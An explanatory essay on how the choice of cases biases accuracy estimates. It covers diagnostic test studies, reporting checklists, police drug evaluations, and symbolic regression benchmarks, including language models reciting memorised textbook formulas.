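Selection can also make a test look less accurate than it is. Rutjes and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes leave out patients whose diagnosis is obvious, because the reference standard, such as a biopsy, is expensive or invasive. The remaining patients are harder to diagnose, so the test's accuracy in them understates its accuracy in the whole group. They suggest that this may be why earlier analyses disagreed about non-consecutive enrolment, since some investigators exclude the hard cases and others exclude the easy ones.

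The last row of the table may have a similar cause. Rutjes and colleagues speculate that a study of only patients referred for the test may miss those who almost certainly have the disease, because they went straight to treatment, and those who almost certainly don't, because they were never referred.

*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes an extreme case. In a study of 1,366 children, pain in the lower right of the abdomen was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without, so it seemed worthless as a sign of the disease. But every child in the study had had their appendix removed. Surgeons rarely operate on a child without that pain, so the study left out nearly all the children who had neither the pain nor appendicitis, for whom the sign would have been correct.

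A study's patients should resemble the people who will get the test, who may be harder or easier to diagnose than everyone with the symptom. If doctors treat obvious urinary infections without waiting for a dipstick, a sample of only the less obvious cases is appropriate. The dipstick's 56% sensitivity in those patients is then the relevant figure, and including the obvious infections would make the study misleading.

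### Why a comparison of clear cases is still a reasonable start

Methodologists often divide research on a new test into four phases. Researchers first ask whether results differ between people known to have the disease and healthy people. They then estimate how well the results separate those two groups. The third phase is the first to include patients whom doctors suspect of having the disease but have not yet diagnosed. Finally, researchers ask whether patients who get the test end up healthier than those who do not.

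Under this scheme, comparing severe cases with healthy controls is acceptable as a first step, provided nobody takes the result for an estimate of accuracy in practice. It is quick and cheap, and it can rule out a bad test. Kohn and colleagues argue that readers can often learn something from a flawed study if they know the direction of its bias. Here the bias usually favours the test, so a test that fails to distinguish severe cases from healthy people is unlikely to do better on anyone else. A good result is much less informative. The 1969 CEA result was a good reason to study patients with bowel symptoms, but some doctors treated it as if it already showed how accurate the test was in those patients.

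The same sequence is common for newer tests. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, note that developers of deep learning programs for reading scans typically start with separate groups of cases and controls, because these are convenient to assemble and make a reference standard easier to establish. They warn that this design forces a yes-or-no distinction on the data and leaves out conditions that resemble the disease.

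### What each remedy prevents

The main remedy is to enrol every patient in whom doctors suspect the condition, one after another, over a fixed period. This stops researchers from picking patients who suit the test. Pavlou and colleagues cite the example of emergency doctors using ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. In a study that enrolled patients consecutively, sensitivity was 70% and specificity 89%. Studies without consecutive enrolment reported a sensitivity of 100% and specificities of 92 to 100%. Differences in the doctors' skill may also explain part of the gap.

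Consecutive enrolment is most useful when the sick and the healthy enter the study by the same route, and nobody knows at entry which group a patient belongs to. The controls are then people who really could have had the disease. A single route also gives the study a meaningful prevalence. Kohn and colleagues describe a study that lacked one. Its investigators took 63 patients with a spinal epidural abscess, a dangerous infection near the spinal cord, and 126 with back pain from other causes, and looked for a combination of fever, spine pain and neurological problems. Five patients with an abscess and one without had all three, so the investigators reported that 83% of patients with the combination had an abscess. That figure holds only if a third of patients with back pain have an abscess, a proportion the investigators set by choosing two controls per case. If the true share were 1%, about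 9% of patients with the combination would have an abscess.

Blind reading keeps the test and the diagnosis from influencing each other. The simplest way to keep the diagnosis from influencing the test is to read the test first. In a study of CT scans for bladder tumours that Pavlou and colleagues cite, two radiologists interpreted the scans before anyone had looked into the bladder with a camera, so they could not have known what the camera would show. The test could influence the diagnosis in a heart failure study that Kohn and colleagues cite, because two cardiologists made the final diagnosis after seeing each patient's chest X-ray. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of their diagnosis, which mainly shows how much weight they gave that sign.

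Reporting results by subgroup lets readers estimate how accurate a test would be for a different mix of patients. Pavlou and colleagues mention a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants. Accuracy, presumably measured by the diagnostic odds ratio, was 14 times as high in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without, so a pooled figure would describe neither group.

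The remaining remedy is to count unclear results, such as blurred scans and borderline readings, even though they give no answer to score. Kohn and colleagues point out that dropping them removes the patients whom the test would have been most likely to get wrong. A strict alternative, called "intention to diagnose", counts an unclear result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. Pavlou and colleagues report its effect on pooled studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries, where calcium deposits often obscure part of the picture. The measure was the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen patient without it. It was 0.93 under the strict rule and between 0.96 and 0.99 under the other ways of handling unclear results. The strict rule may be too harsh, because in practice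 a doctor with an unreadable scan would order another test, so it is best to report the unclear results separately as well.

### STARD and QUADAS

Two sets of rules now cover most of these points. STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, lists what researchers should include when they publish a study. Reviewers use QUADAS, the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies, to judge published studies.

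STARD first appeared in 2003. The current general version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), lists 30 items. Researchers must report how they identified patients, whether they enrolled them consecutively, what the people reading each test knew, and how they handled unclear results. They must also report how severe the disease was in those who had it and what the others had instead, so that readers can judge the case mix. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a version for tests based on AI.

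The first version of QUADAS had 14 questions, beginning with whether the patients were representative of those who would receive the test in practice. The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form* includes a question about whether the researchers avoided a case–control design, in which they recruit sick and healthy people separately. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published *QUADAS-3* in February 2026. Reviewers now first describe an ideal trial for their question, then judge each accuracy estimate rather than the study as a whole. Judging estimates separately suits spectrum effects better because one study can contain a sound estimate for one group of patients and a misleading one for another.

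Reporting has improved only slightly. Bossuyt and colleagues cite an average gain of 1.4 items per study after the 2003 version of STARD. *European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow STARD in 2017. In *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy studies?*, Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022) found that the average number of items reported rose from 15.1 of 29 in 2015 to 16.3 in 2019.

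Making the checklist mandatory may work somewhat better. The journal *Radiology* did so in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use the Standards …?*, compared 39 of its studies from 2015 with 27 from 2019 and found that the later studies reported 2.2 more items on average. The share that stated how they had sampled their patients rose from 56% to 93%, but the share that explained how they had handled unclear results fell from 28% to 22%.

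A study can follow STARD perfectly and still compare the very ill with the very well, as long as it reports doing so. In *Radiology*, Stahl and colleagues found separately recruited cases and controls in 13% of studies from 2015 and 15% from 2019. These figures give no sign that the design became less common, although the samples are too small to detect a modest change. In some fields, poor selection is still the norm. *Non-coding RNAs as diagnostic biomarkers for preeclampsia*, a review of possible blood tests for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, rated 39 of 40 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias from patient selection.

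### The same questions applied to police drug tests

The QUADAS questions can also be applied to tests outside medicine. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, used the original 14 to examine research that prosecutors in the United States cite in drugged-driving trials. A police officer trained as a "drug recognition expert" questions and examines a suspect, then gives an opinion on whether drugs have impaired the person's driving and which category of drug is responsible. Three studies, known as Bigelow, Compton and Adler, are the main evidence that these opinions are accurate.

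In Bigelow's laboratory study, healthy young men took known doses of drugs. When officers judged a man intoxicated, he had received an active drug 98.7% of the time. But the highlighted figures came from men on high doses, three and six times the usual prescription. For every drug given at more than one dose, officers were less accurate at the lower dose. Applying the high-dose figures to ordinary drivers would therefore introduce spectrum bias.

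The other two studies used real drivers whom police had already arrested. Kane calls this problem "forensic spectrum bias", since other officers had found these drivers' impairment obvious enough to justify an arrest. Compton also included only drivers who still seemed impaired on a brief second check, and 72% of them had taken more than one drug. This objection is less convincing than the one about doses, because officers carry out these evaluations on people already suspected of impaired driving. A sample of arrested drivers may therefore be close to the right population, though Compton's second check narrowed the sample further.

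The way the studies counted correct answers is a bigger problem. Compton reported that when officers said drugs were present, laboratory tests found them 94% of the time. This positive predictive value depends heavily on the share of drivers who had taken drugs. If 90% had, an officer who said that every driver had taken drugs would be right 90% of the time. The 94% also counts an officer as correct for naming a stimulant when the laboratory found a sedative. Adler highlighted 83.5%, but according to Kane, officers correctly predicted the laboratory findings in only 43% of drivers.

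The officers' predictions also lacked independence. In Adler's study, 434 drivers admitted to taking drugs and officers made 682 predictions, so up to 64% of the predictions may have followed a confession. All three studies used the wrong reference standard. It established that a person had taken a drug, but the officer's opinion and the criminal charge concerned impairment. Traces of some drugs remain in the body for days after the effects have worn off.

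Kane wrote the paper alone, and some answers on the checklist depend on judgement. His criticisms show that the published figures do not establish how accurate the officers are, but they do not reveal the correct figures. Finding those would require a study of consecutive suspects, including sober ones, that measured impairment directly and limited the officers' evidence to the physical examination.

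## The Feynman equations as a test of symbolic regression

In 2020 the symbolic regression program AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a test set taken from the textbook *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Other researchers then tried AI Feynman and its rivals on noisier data, more realistic measurements and less familiar formulas, and recovery rates fell, in some tests to zero. CEA has a similar history, and the main difficulty in both is that settings, scoring rules and cases often changed at the same time. The few later tests of symbolic regression that changed only the cases give the best estimate of how much the choice of cases matters.

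### How AI Feynman finds the law of gravitation

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so a program that simply tried them all could run for longer than the age of the universe. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Feynman*, get around this by exploiting six properties that formulas in physics often have:

- The variables have known units, such as metres or kilograms.
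- The formula, or part of it, is a polynomial of low degree, such as x² + 3xy.
- It combines a small set of elementary operations, each with one or two inputs.
- It is smooth, without jumps or breaks.
- It has a symmetry. For example, it may depend only on the difference between two coordinates, so that shifting both by the same amount changes nothing.
- It is separable, meaning that it splits into a sum or product of parts with no variables in common.

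Newton's law of gravitation has all of them. For two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, the force is

F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

AI Feynman receives a table of numbers, with columns for the force and nine other quantities (G, the two masses and six coordinates), along with a list of their units.

1. Both sides of a physical equation must have the same units. The program therefore divides the force by Gm₁²/x₁² and replaces the nine quantities with six pure numbers, such as a = m₂/m₁ and b = x₂/x₁. Call the other four c, d, e and f; they are the y and z coordinates divided by x₁. The formula still to be found is a / [(b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²].
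2. The program trains a neural network to predict the output from these six numbers. The network gives no formula, but it can estimate the output at points missing from the table, which the next two checks require.
3. To look for symmetries, the program adds the same amount to two variables and sees whether the network's output changes. Shifting c and d together makes no difference, so it replaces them with g = c − d. In the same way, it replaces e and f with h = e − f. Four variables remain.
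4. To look for separability, it checks whether the output is a product of two parts that share no variables. It finds that one part depends only on a and the other only on b, g and h, and now has two smaller problems.
5. It tries to fit each part with a polynomial of degree four or less. The first part is just a. The second is not a polynomial, but the program also tries simple transformations of the output, and one divided by the second part is (b − 1)² + g² + h².

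When no polynomial fits, the program uses brute force, trying every valid string of symbols in order of length. It needed this step for most of the 100 equations, but not for gravitation.

The neural network makes the method powerful, but it requires a lot of data with little noise. The program needed about a million data points to find the law of gravitation and failed if the noise exceeded one part in 100,000. It found most of the other equations, which did not need the network, from just ten points.

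### The results in 2020

Udrescu and Tegmark compared their program, AI Feynman, with Eureqa, a commercial program they considered the best available. Eureqa uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate formulas and repeatedly mutates and recombines those that fit best. With up to two hours of computing time per problem, Eureqa solved 71 of the 100 equations and AI Feynman solved them all. On 20 harder equations from more advanced textbooks, Eureqa solved 3 (15%) and AI Feynman solved 18 (90%).

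The 90% is a better estimate of the program's ability than the 100%. Udrescu and Tegmark call the 100 equations a training set because they adjusted the program and its settings to do well on them. They chose the 20 harder equations only after fixing the settings. With just 20 equations, though, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% runs from about 68% to 99%.

The testers used their knowledge of the answers in one small way when comparing AI Feynman with its rival, Eureqa. They let Eureqa use the inverse sine and cosine only on problems that needed them, which gave it a hint about the solution. This helped Eureqa, so it cannot explain AI Feynman's lead.

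### How clear-cut the cases were

Udrescu and Tegmark left out equations with derivatives or integrals, which excludes much of physics. They favoured the more complex of the remaining equations in the *Lectures*, but many of the 100 they chose are still short. Dimensional analysis alone was enough to solve about a quarter of the 100.

The data were also unusually favorable. Each table had 100,000 rows computed from the formula, with no noise in the main test. The variables were sampled uniformly between 1 and 5, with small adjustments to avoid problems such as division by zero. Each table included all the relevant variables and no irrelevant ones.

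The data also included columns for the constants of nature. The speed of light, for instance, took values from 1 to 5, so the data showed how a particle's energy changes with the speed of light, which no experimenter can measure. Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023), in *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints*, point out that treating constants as variables gives extra weight to the simplification techniques that AI Feynman introduced. The test set therefore suits AI Feynman, the program it was released with.

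Some problems were effectively the same. For example, friction is a coefficient times a force, and the force on a charge is the charge times the electric field. With every variable between 1 and 5, both problems amount to multiplying two columns of numbers. According to *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, about a quarter of the problems have at least one such duplicate.

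### Formulas that lack the six properties

Udrescu and Tegmark also tested both programs on a set of formulas that are mostly arbitrary combinations of elementary functions. AI Feynman recovered 66.7% of them and Eureqa 48.9%, which are 33 and 22 percentage points below their scores on the Feynman equations. Udrescu and Tegmark attribute AI Feynman's drop to the lack of symmetry, separability and similar properties that it exploits. That is probably only part of the reason, because Eureqa does not test for those properties and its score also dropped. Perhaps the 11-point difference, a third of AI Feynman's drop, comes from the missing properties and the rest from formulas that are harder for any program.

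AI Feynman missed two of the harder textbook equations because it could not find a property it needed. One gives the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves. This equation is separable, but a fifth power in it made the neural network too inaccurate to detect that. Brute force, the only remaining method, would have taken about two years. For the other equation, it would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe.

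A high recovery rate on the Feynman equations is therefore evidence about formulas with the six properties. Whether it applies to undiscovered laws depends on how many of them have those properties. Physicists have some reason to expect that many do, since the properties are common across very different areas of physics, although the explanation for this is disputed. But the same properties make a law easier for people to find, so the laws already in textbooks may have them more often than undiscovered ones. In economics or ecology, where variables often lack meaningful units, there is less reason to expect undiscovered laws to have them.

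### Adding noise

*Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021) introduced SRBench, a common test for 14 symbolic regression programs. Of its 252 problems, 130 have a known formula, mostly from the Feynman set. SRBench tests each program on these 130 with no noise and with noise of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Its developers warn that known formulas with artificial data are not enough to judge performance on real problems, so they also include real datasets with no known formula.

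Tenachi and colleagues compared SRBench's results on the Feynman equations with those of their own program, PhySO. PhySO builds a formula symbol by symbol and allows only symbols that keep the units consistent. Without noise it recovered 58.5% of the equations, and AI Feynman 2.0, a later version of the 2020 program, recovered slightly fewer. At 10% noise PhySO recovered more than 53%, but AI Feynman 2.0 recovered 0.7%. Another leading program, uDSR, recovered the most equations without noise but only 10.7% at 10% noise. Even 0.1% noise nearly halved the recovery rates of many strong programs.

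This is a clear spectrum effect because the formulas and the scoring stayed the same. It also changed which program looked best. On clean data, AI Feynman 2.0 and PhySO seem about equally good, so a scientist could not tell from that comparison that one of them is nearly useless on real measurements. PhySO's developers ran their own program, which had the advantage of being given the units, but neither fact explains why the other programs' performance collapsed.

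A failed search is less harmful if the user can see that it failed. When AI Feynman 2.0 missed the right formula, its answers contained an average of 147 symbols and 18 fitted constants, so few physicists would mistake them for laws of nature.

### Realistic measurements and irrelevant variables

*Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* rebuilt the 120 Feynman problems as a new benchmark called SRSD. Its developers set the constants of nature to their real values and chose ranges for the other variables to match a typical experiment. Most variables span two orders of magnitude instead of lying between 1 and 5. The range must be wide enough because different laws can give similar results over a narrow one. At low speeds, for example, Einstein's rule for adding velocities nearly matches simple addition.

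The developers also rated 30 of the problems easy, 40 medium and 50 hard, according to the number of operations in the formula and the width of the ranges. They made a second version of each problem with one to three irrelevant variables added. The table gives recovery rates for three of the eight programs they tested.

| Program | Easy | Medium | Hard | All 120 | All 120, with irrelevant variables |
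|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 60% | 30% | 4% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| uDSR | 50% | 17.5% | 4% | 20% | 5% |
| AI Feynman 2.0 | 30% | 2.5% | 2% | 9.2% | 0% |

AI Feynman's low score may be partly due to the fixed constants. The original program could find an unknown constant that multiplied a whole formula or was added to it, but it had no general way to fit one inside the formula, such as the speed of light in √(1 − v²/c²). This limitation did not matter when the speed of light had its own column in the data.

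The irrelevant variables did not change the underlying laws, but PySR's successes fell from 32 problems to 8. This test is important because scientists rarely know in advance which measurements matter. However, the irrelevant variables were somewhat artificial. Their typical size could be anything from about 10⁻³² to 10³², which might cause arithmetic problems that ordinary measurements would not. On the other hand, they were random and unrelated to the real variables. In a real experiment, an irrelevant quantity often rises and falls with a relevant one, which makes it harder to exclude.

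An irrelevant variable also works like a small negative control, because a sound program should leave it out. PySR included at least one irrelevant variable in about two thirds of its formulas. None of those formulas fitted the data almost perfectly, so a user who insisted on a very close fit would have rejected them. That precaution would not have worked with another program, DSR, because about 45% of its closely fitting formulas contained an irrelevant variable.

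### Data from real discoveries

Another benchmark, EmpiricalBench, uses nine laws that scientists originally found from measurements, including Kepler's third law, the ideal gas law and Hubble's law that more distant galaxies recede faster. According to *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, programs must work out the constants themselves. The benchmark uses the original measurements where they were easy to obtain, such as Edwin Hubble's from 1929, and simulated data with realistic ranges and noise for the other laws.

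Six programs each made five attempts at every law. PySR succeeded in 35 of its 45 attempts (78%), DSR in 22, Operon in 9 and QLattice in 5. The other two never succeeded. Hubble's law is only a straight line through the origin, but four of the six programs failed to recover it in any attempt. Two of those four found a formula that was wrong only by a constant.

PySR's 78% on EmpiricalBench is hard to compare with its 26.7% on SRSD. PySR's developer created EmpiricalBench and ran all the programs, and acknowledges being better placed to get PySR running smoothly. On EmpiricalBench, an attempt also counted as a success if the right law appeared anywhere in the program's list of candidate formulas, whereas on SRSD only one formula per problem was scored. The measurements in EmpiricalBench were more realistic, but the laws were just as famous. They were also a selected sample, since human scientists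 could find all nine from data.

Researchers have also tested symbolic regression on data from a single field. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) cites a test of 12 methods on 28 cosmology datasets, in which most methods performed poorly. The paper presents this as evidence of a gap between general benchmarks and specialised science.

### Longer formulas and unfamiliar ranges

The length of the formula has a larger effect than most features of the data. PySR recovered 29% of the secret formulas in ERBench. The procedure that generated them is also secret, so developers cannot tune a program to them and a language model cannot recite them. In a separate experiment, Kahlmeyer and colleagues gave PySR 40 of the Feynman equations with different amounts of data. It recovered 96.5% of them with five data points per variable and all of them with 80. A second program recovered all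 40 every time, so these must have been easy equations. Anyone who saw only this experiment would conclude that PySR almost never fails.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues also found that PySR did worse with more noise and better with more data, but they identify the complexity of the formula as PySR's main limitation. All the programs ran with their default settings, which may partly explain why some of the others scored near zero on the secret formulas.

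A single average hides how a method's performance varies with the difficulty of the problem. In *Call for Action*, an update of SRBench, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the earlier version reported only overall results and did not group problems by difficulty. The earlier version therefore had the same fault as a medical study that pools mild and severe cases.

For some programs, the range of the data matters even when the formula is short. PySR starts a new search for each dataset. A pre-trained program has already learned from a huge number of random formulas and their data, so it can translate a new dataset directly into a formula. This is much faster, but it works best when the new dataset resembles the training data.

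Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, tested this with the known formulas from SRBench. They drew the data from each program's full training range, a small part of that range, or entirely outside it. The best pre-trained program, NeSymReS, recovered 31% of the formulas when the data covered its full training range. It did markedly worse when the data covered only a small part of that range, and worse still when the data lay outside it. PySR recovered just over 45% in all three conditions.

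The comparison is good because every program was tested on the same formulas and scored by the same rule. It is somewhat unfair to NeSymReS in absolute terms, because NeSymReS was trained only on formulas with up to three variables and many in SRBench have more. But this handicap was the same for every range, so it doesn't explain the decline.

Voigt and colleagues also ran a simpler test with y = x². NeSymReS and another pre-trained program, SymFormer, recovered it reliably from data like their training data, but failed after a small shift or rescaling of the inputs. They had apparently learned what a parabola looks like over one range rather than how to recognise a square. Changing the range doesn't make the problems harder for every method, since PySR stayed at 45%. Whether a change in case mix matters depends on how the program works, just as the choice of controls matters for some medical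 tests and not for others.

### How much depends on the scoring

Recovery rates can also change when the problems stay the same. On the SRSD problems, the rate for PySR's search engine rose from 26.7% to 44.7% when *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* accepted equivalent forms. A scientist would accept either v₄² − v₅² or (v₄ − v₅)(v₄ + v₅), but the algebra software that checks answers sometimes fails to identify two such formulas as equal. The new benchmark keeps a list of acceptable forms for each problem, and people add to it after inspecting the programs' output.

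The increase of 18 points is not purely an effect of scoring, because the search changed as well:

- The new benchmark limited the length of candidate formulas to 50% more than that of the true formula. A scientist looking for an unknown law could not set this limit, and the paper concedes that it introduces some bias.
- It checked the list of candidates about every 15 seconds and stopped as soon as a correct one appeared. The program no longer had to pick the right formula from its own list.
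- It used 200 data points and five runs per problem, and dropped three of the 120 problems because of software trouble.

Evidence from ERBench suggests that unrecognised equivalent forms may account for little of the increase. Kahlmeyer and colleagues scored answers both with algebra software and by comparing numerical outputs at 1,000 random points, and the two methods gave the same recovery rates. However, their algebra check tried several kinds of simplification in turn, so a simpler check might miss more equivalent forms.

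Under the new rules, PySR still did far better on easy problems (86%) than on medium (46%) or hard ones (17.4%). Another program, TiSR, recovered 69.4% of all the problems, including 100% of the easy ones and 42.6% of the hard ones. More generous rules and better programs raise the scores, but the gap between easy and hard problems remains large.

### How much of the fall comes from harder cases

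AI Feynman solved 118 of the 120 textbook equations (98%) when its developers tested it. In SRBench, the later version recovered slightly less than 58.5% of nearly the same set, also without noise. Neither harder equations nor stricter scoring can explain this drop of about 40 points. The two sets were nearly the same, and SRBench accepts a formula that is off by a constant offset or factor, which the original test did not.

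SRBench supplied 10,000 data points instead of 100,000, but almost all of the first 100 equations had needed no more than 10,000. Tenachi and colleagues imply that the SRBench runs did not use the units, but the original program solved 93 of the 100 equations without them. The most likely remaining causes are that the program had changed and that its developers were no longer tuning it.

The recovery rate then fell to 9.2% with realistic ranges and constants, and to zero when irrelevant variables were added. Harder cases therefore account for at most about 60% of the total fall from 98%. Adding 10% noise to the original data lowers the rate to nearly zero and gives the same estimate. The comparisons for noise and irrelevant variables are clean, but the one for realistic ranges is less so because different researchers ran the program with different settings.

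For PySR, the same step provides no good evidence that realistic ranges matter. PySR recovered about 45% of the SRBench formulas and 26.7% of the SRSD problems. But it recovered 44.7% of the SRSD problems under the 2025 rules, so a change of settings and scoring is enough to remove the difference. Adding irrelevant variables, with the same formulas, ranges and scoring, lowered PySR's recovery rate from 26.7% by 20 percentage points.

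The odds that PySR solves an SRSD problem are 36 times as high for easy problems as for hard ones under the original scoring, and 29 times as high under the 2025 rules. For the urine dipstick, the odds of detecting an infection were about 9 times as high in patients with obvious symptoms as in other patients. The effect of difficulty may therefore be larger in symbolic regression, but PySR solved only two of the hard problems under the original scoring, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 36 is wide, from about 7 to 180.

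## Textbook laws rewritten so that language models cannot recite them

PySR and AI Feynman were not trained on physics textbooks, so a high recovery rate on the Feynman equations is misleading mainly if those equations are unusually easy. Since 2024, many symbolic regression programs have proposed formulas using a large language model, which is trained on a huge amount of text that almost certainly includes the Feynman equations. If the prompt says that the inputs are two masses and a distance and the output is a force, the model can produce Newton's law of gravitation without using the data.

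A radiologist who has seen the biopsy report may likewise identify the tumour on a scan that is too blurred to show it. The reading is correct, but it provides little information about the scan. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein distinguished this lack of independence from a narrow spectrum of patients.

Recitation and an easy case mix can occur separately. A formula that multiplies three measurements from an obscure experiment is easy to find from data, but a language model cannot recite it. Planck's law for the radiation of a hot body is much harder to find, but it is in every textbook on the subject. PySR benefits only when a formula is easy, whereas a language model also benefits when the formula is famous.

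Let c be the share of problems whose answer the model can recite, and d the share of the others that it solves from the data. The recovery rate is then

r = c + (1 − c)d

A model cannot recite an undiscovered law, so its expected success rate on new laws of similar difficulty is d, its success rate on the laws it cannot recite. If a model gets 80% of a benchmark right by reciting and scores 90% overall, it found half of the remaining laws, so d is 50%. Reweighting the results cannot correct for recitation, just as it cannot correct medical test readings that were influenced by the diagnosis.

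### Two ways to disguise a known law

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, built 239 problems that were meant to prevent recitation. Of these, 111 are Feynman equations solved for a different variable, a set called LSR-Transform. One of the originals gives the average energy of an oscillator:

E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x²

Here m is the mass, x the amplitude, ω the driving frequency and ω₀ the natural frequency. Solving for the mass gives

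m = 4E / [(ω² + ω₀²)x²]

and solving for the driving frequency gives

ω = √(4E/(mx²) − ω₀²)

The physics is the same, but textbooks rarely print either of these forms. The prompt still describes the variables, so the model can use what it has learned about oscillators.

The other 128 problems, called LSR-Synth, add invented terms to standard ones. In one chemical example, a substance with concentration A reacts at the rate

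dA/dt = −kA² + k₂A²/(1 + βA⁴)

The first term is ordinary second-order kinetics, which a model can recall. The second is invented, so the model has to find it from the data. At low concentrations βA⁴ is close to zero, and the right-hand side is almost exactly (k₂ − k)A², which looks like an ordinary second-order reaction. The model therefore needs measurements at higher concentrations to detect the extra term.

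GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, proposed the terms for the formulas in LSR-Synth and judged whether each combination was new, and two experts checked that the results were plausible. Some of the terms are odd, such as the sine of the square root of a concentration. The formulas are therefore hard to recite, but they may not resemble the laws that chemists have yet to find.

To show that models recite the originals, Shojaee and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to propose formulas repeatedly for 100 Feynman problems and for the new problems. On the Feynman problems, the numerical error dropped sharply within the first few attempts, and the formulas were correct much more often than on the new ones. Recitation would produce this pattern, but so would formulas easy enough to guess quickly, so withholding the data is a better check.

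### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Shojaee and colleagues tested three search methods, each with three language models and 1,000 model calls per problem. GPT-4o judged whether a formula had the right form, ignoring the values of constants. It agreed with human judges on 94.6% of a sample of 130.

LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini had the best score on LSR-Transform, 31.5%. In this method, the language model writes candidate formulas as short programs, an optimiser fits their constants, and the best candidates go into the next prompt.

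The paper gives 28.1% as the best score on LSR-Synth, which is a small case of spectrum bias because that score covers only the 25 problems from materials science. It comes from LaSR, which combines a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, with PySR's search. The same combination scored 2.8% in chemistry, 8.3% in biology and 9.9% in physics. When scores are weighted by the number of problems in each field, the best combination on the whole of LSR-Synth was LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini, at about 14%.

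Scores for finding the right formula rose only a little in 2026. In *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept training the language model during the search and reached 34.2% on LSR-Transform. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) reports 12.7% on LSR-Synth, compared with 5.2% for PySR.

Papers that count a problem as solved if the formula's predictions are close enough report much higher figures. *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discarded the worst 5% of predictions and required the rest to be within 1%. *InsightSR* (Ling, Cun and Chen, 2026) required every prediction to be within 10%. The table weights the LSR-Synth results by the number of problems in each field.

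| Source and language model | What counts as success | LSR-Transform | LSR-Synth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Right formula | 31.5% | about 14% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Right formula | 34.2% | about 16% |
| *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, Qwen3-Coder | Right formula | – | 12.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Predictions within 1% | 40.5% | about 44% |
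| Ling and colleagues, Qwen-3.5 27B | Predictions within 10% | 80.2% | about 60% |

A close fit is weak evidence that a formula is right. On the materials science problems, 92% of the formulas that Wang and colleagues found were accurate to within 10%, but only 12% had the right form. *L2G-SR* (2026) reports better fits than earlier methods on LSR-Transform and in all four fields of LSR-Synth, but those fits are also weak evidence that it found the right formulas.

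*AutoSR* (2026) describes a method that found the right formula for all six LSR-Transform problems it was tested on, in 6 to 16 minutes each. The six problems were selected rather than randomly sampled. If they had been a random sample, six successes out of six would suggest a recovery rate above 50%. It is also hard to tell whether earlier methods had failed on these six, because Shojaee and colleagues did not release results for individual problems.

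Most of these tests used small or old language models, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

### Solving the rewritten problems without data

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave newer language models the descriptions of the LSR-Transform problems but no data. This tests whether a model can recall a published formula from the names of its variables, which is called cold recall, and then rearrange it. In the original tests without data, Llama-3.1-8B had solved 3.6% of the problems and GPT-4o-mini 7.2%. Of the newer models, o4-mini solved 34.2% and GPT-4.1 solved 35.1%, both more than any method had solved with data when LSR-Transform came out.

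When o4-mini was asked for the mass in the oscillator problem, it worked out the average energy from standard mechanics and then solved for m, which takes one line of algebra. Rewriting equations this way was a reasonable defence against the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested, but a much weaker one against models released in 2025. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* leaves out LSR-Transform because models may still get clues from the original equations.

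These figures give a rough correction for recitation. With c at 7.2% for GPT-4o-mini, a score of 31.5% implies that d is about 26%, so recitation inflated that score only slightly. The true c may be higher, since 1,000 calls give a model many chances to reproduce a memorized formula. The correction would be much larger for a method built on GPT-4.1, for which a score of 50% would imply that d is about 23%.

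### Changing the law itself

NewtonBench has a stronger defence, because its laws are false in the real world. Zheng and colleagues started from 12 laws of physics and changed their exponents or operations. They made three small alterations of each law, then altered each result further to get a medium and a large version. Every step involved one or two changes. One series for gravitation is:

- Original: F = Gm₁m₂/r²
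- Small alteration: F = G′m₁m₂/r^1.5
- Medium alteration: F = G′(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5
- Large alteration: F = G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5

The constant G′ has whatever units make the two sides agree. Reciting Newton's law gives the wrong answer for all three altered versions. Zheng and colleagues also tested three models on the altered laws without giving them data, and none solved any of the laws, even with a hint that the law differed from the real one.

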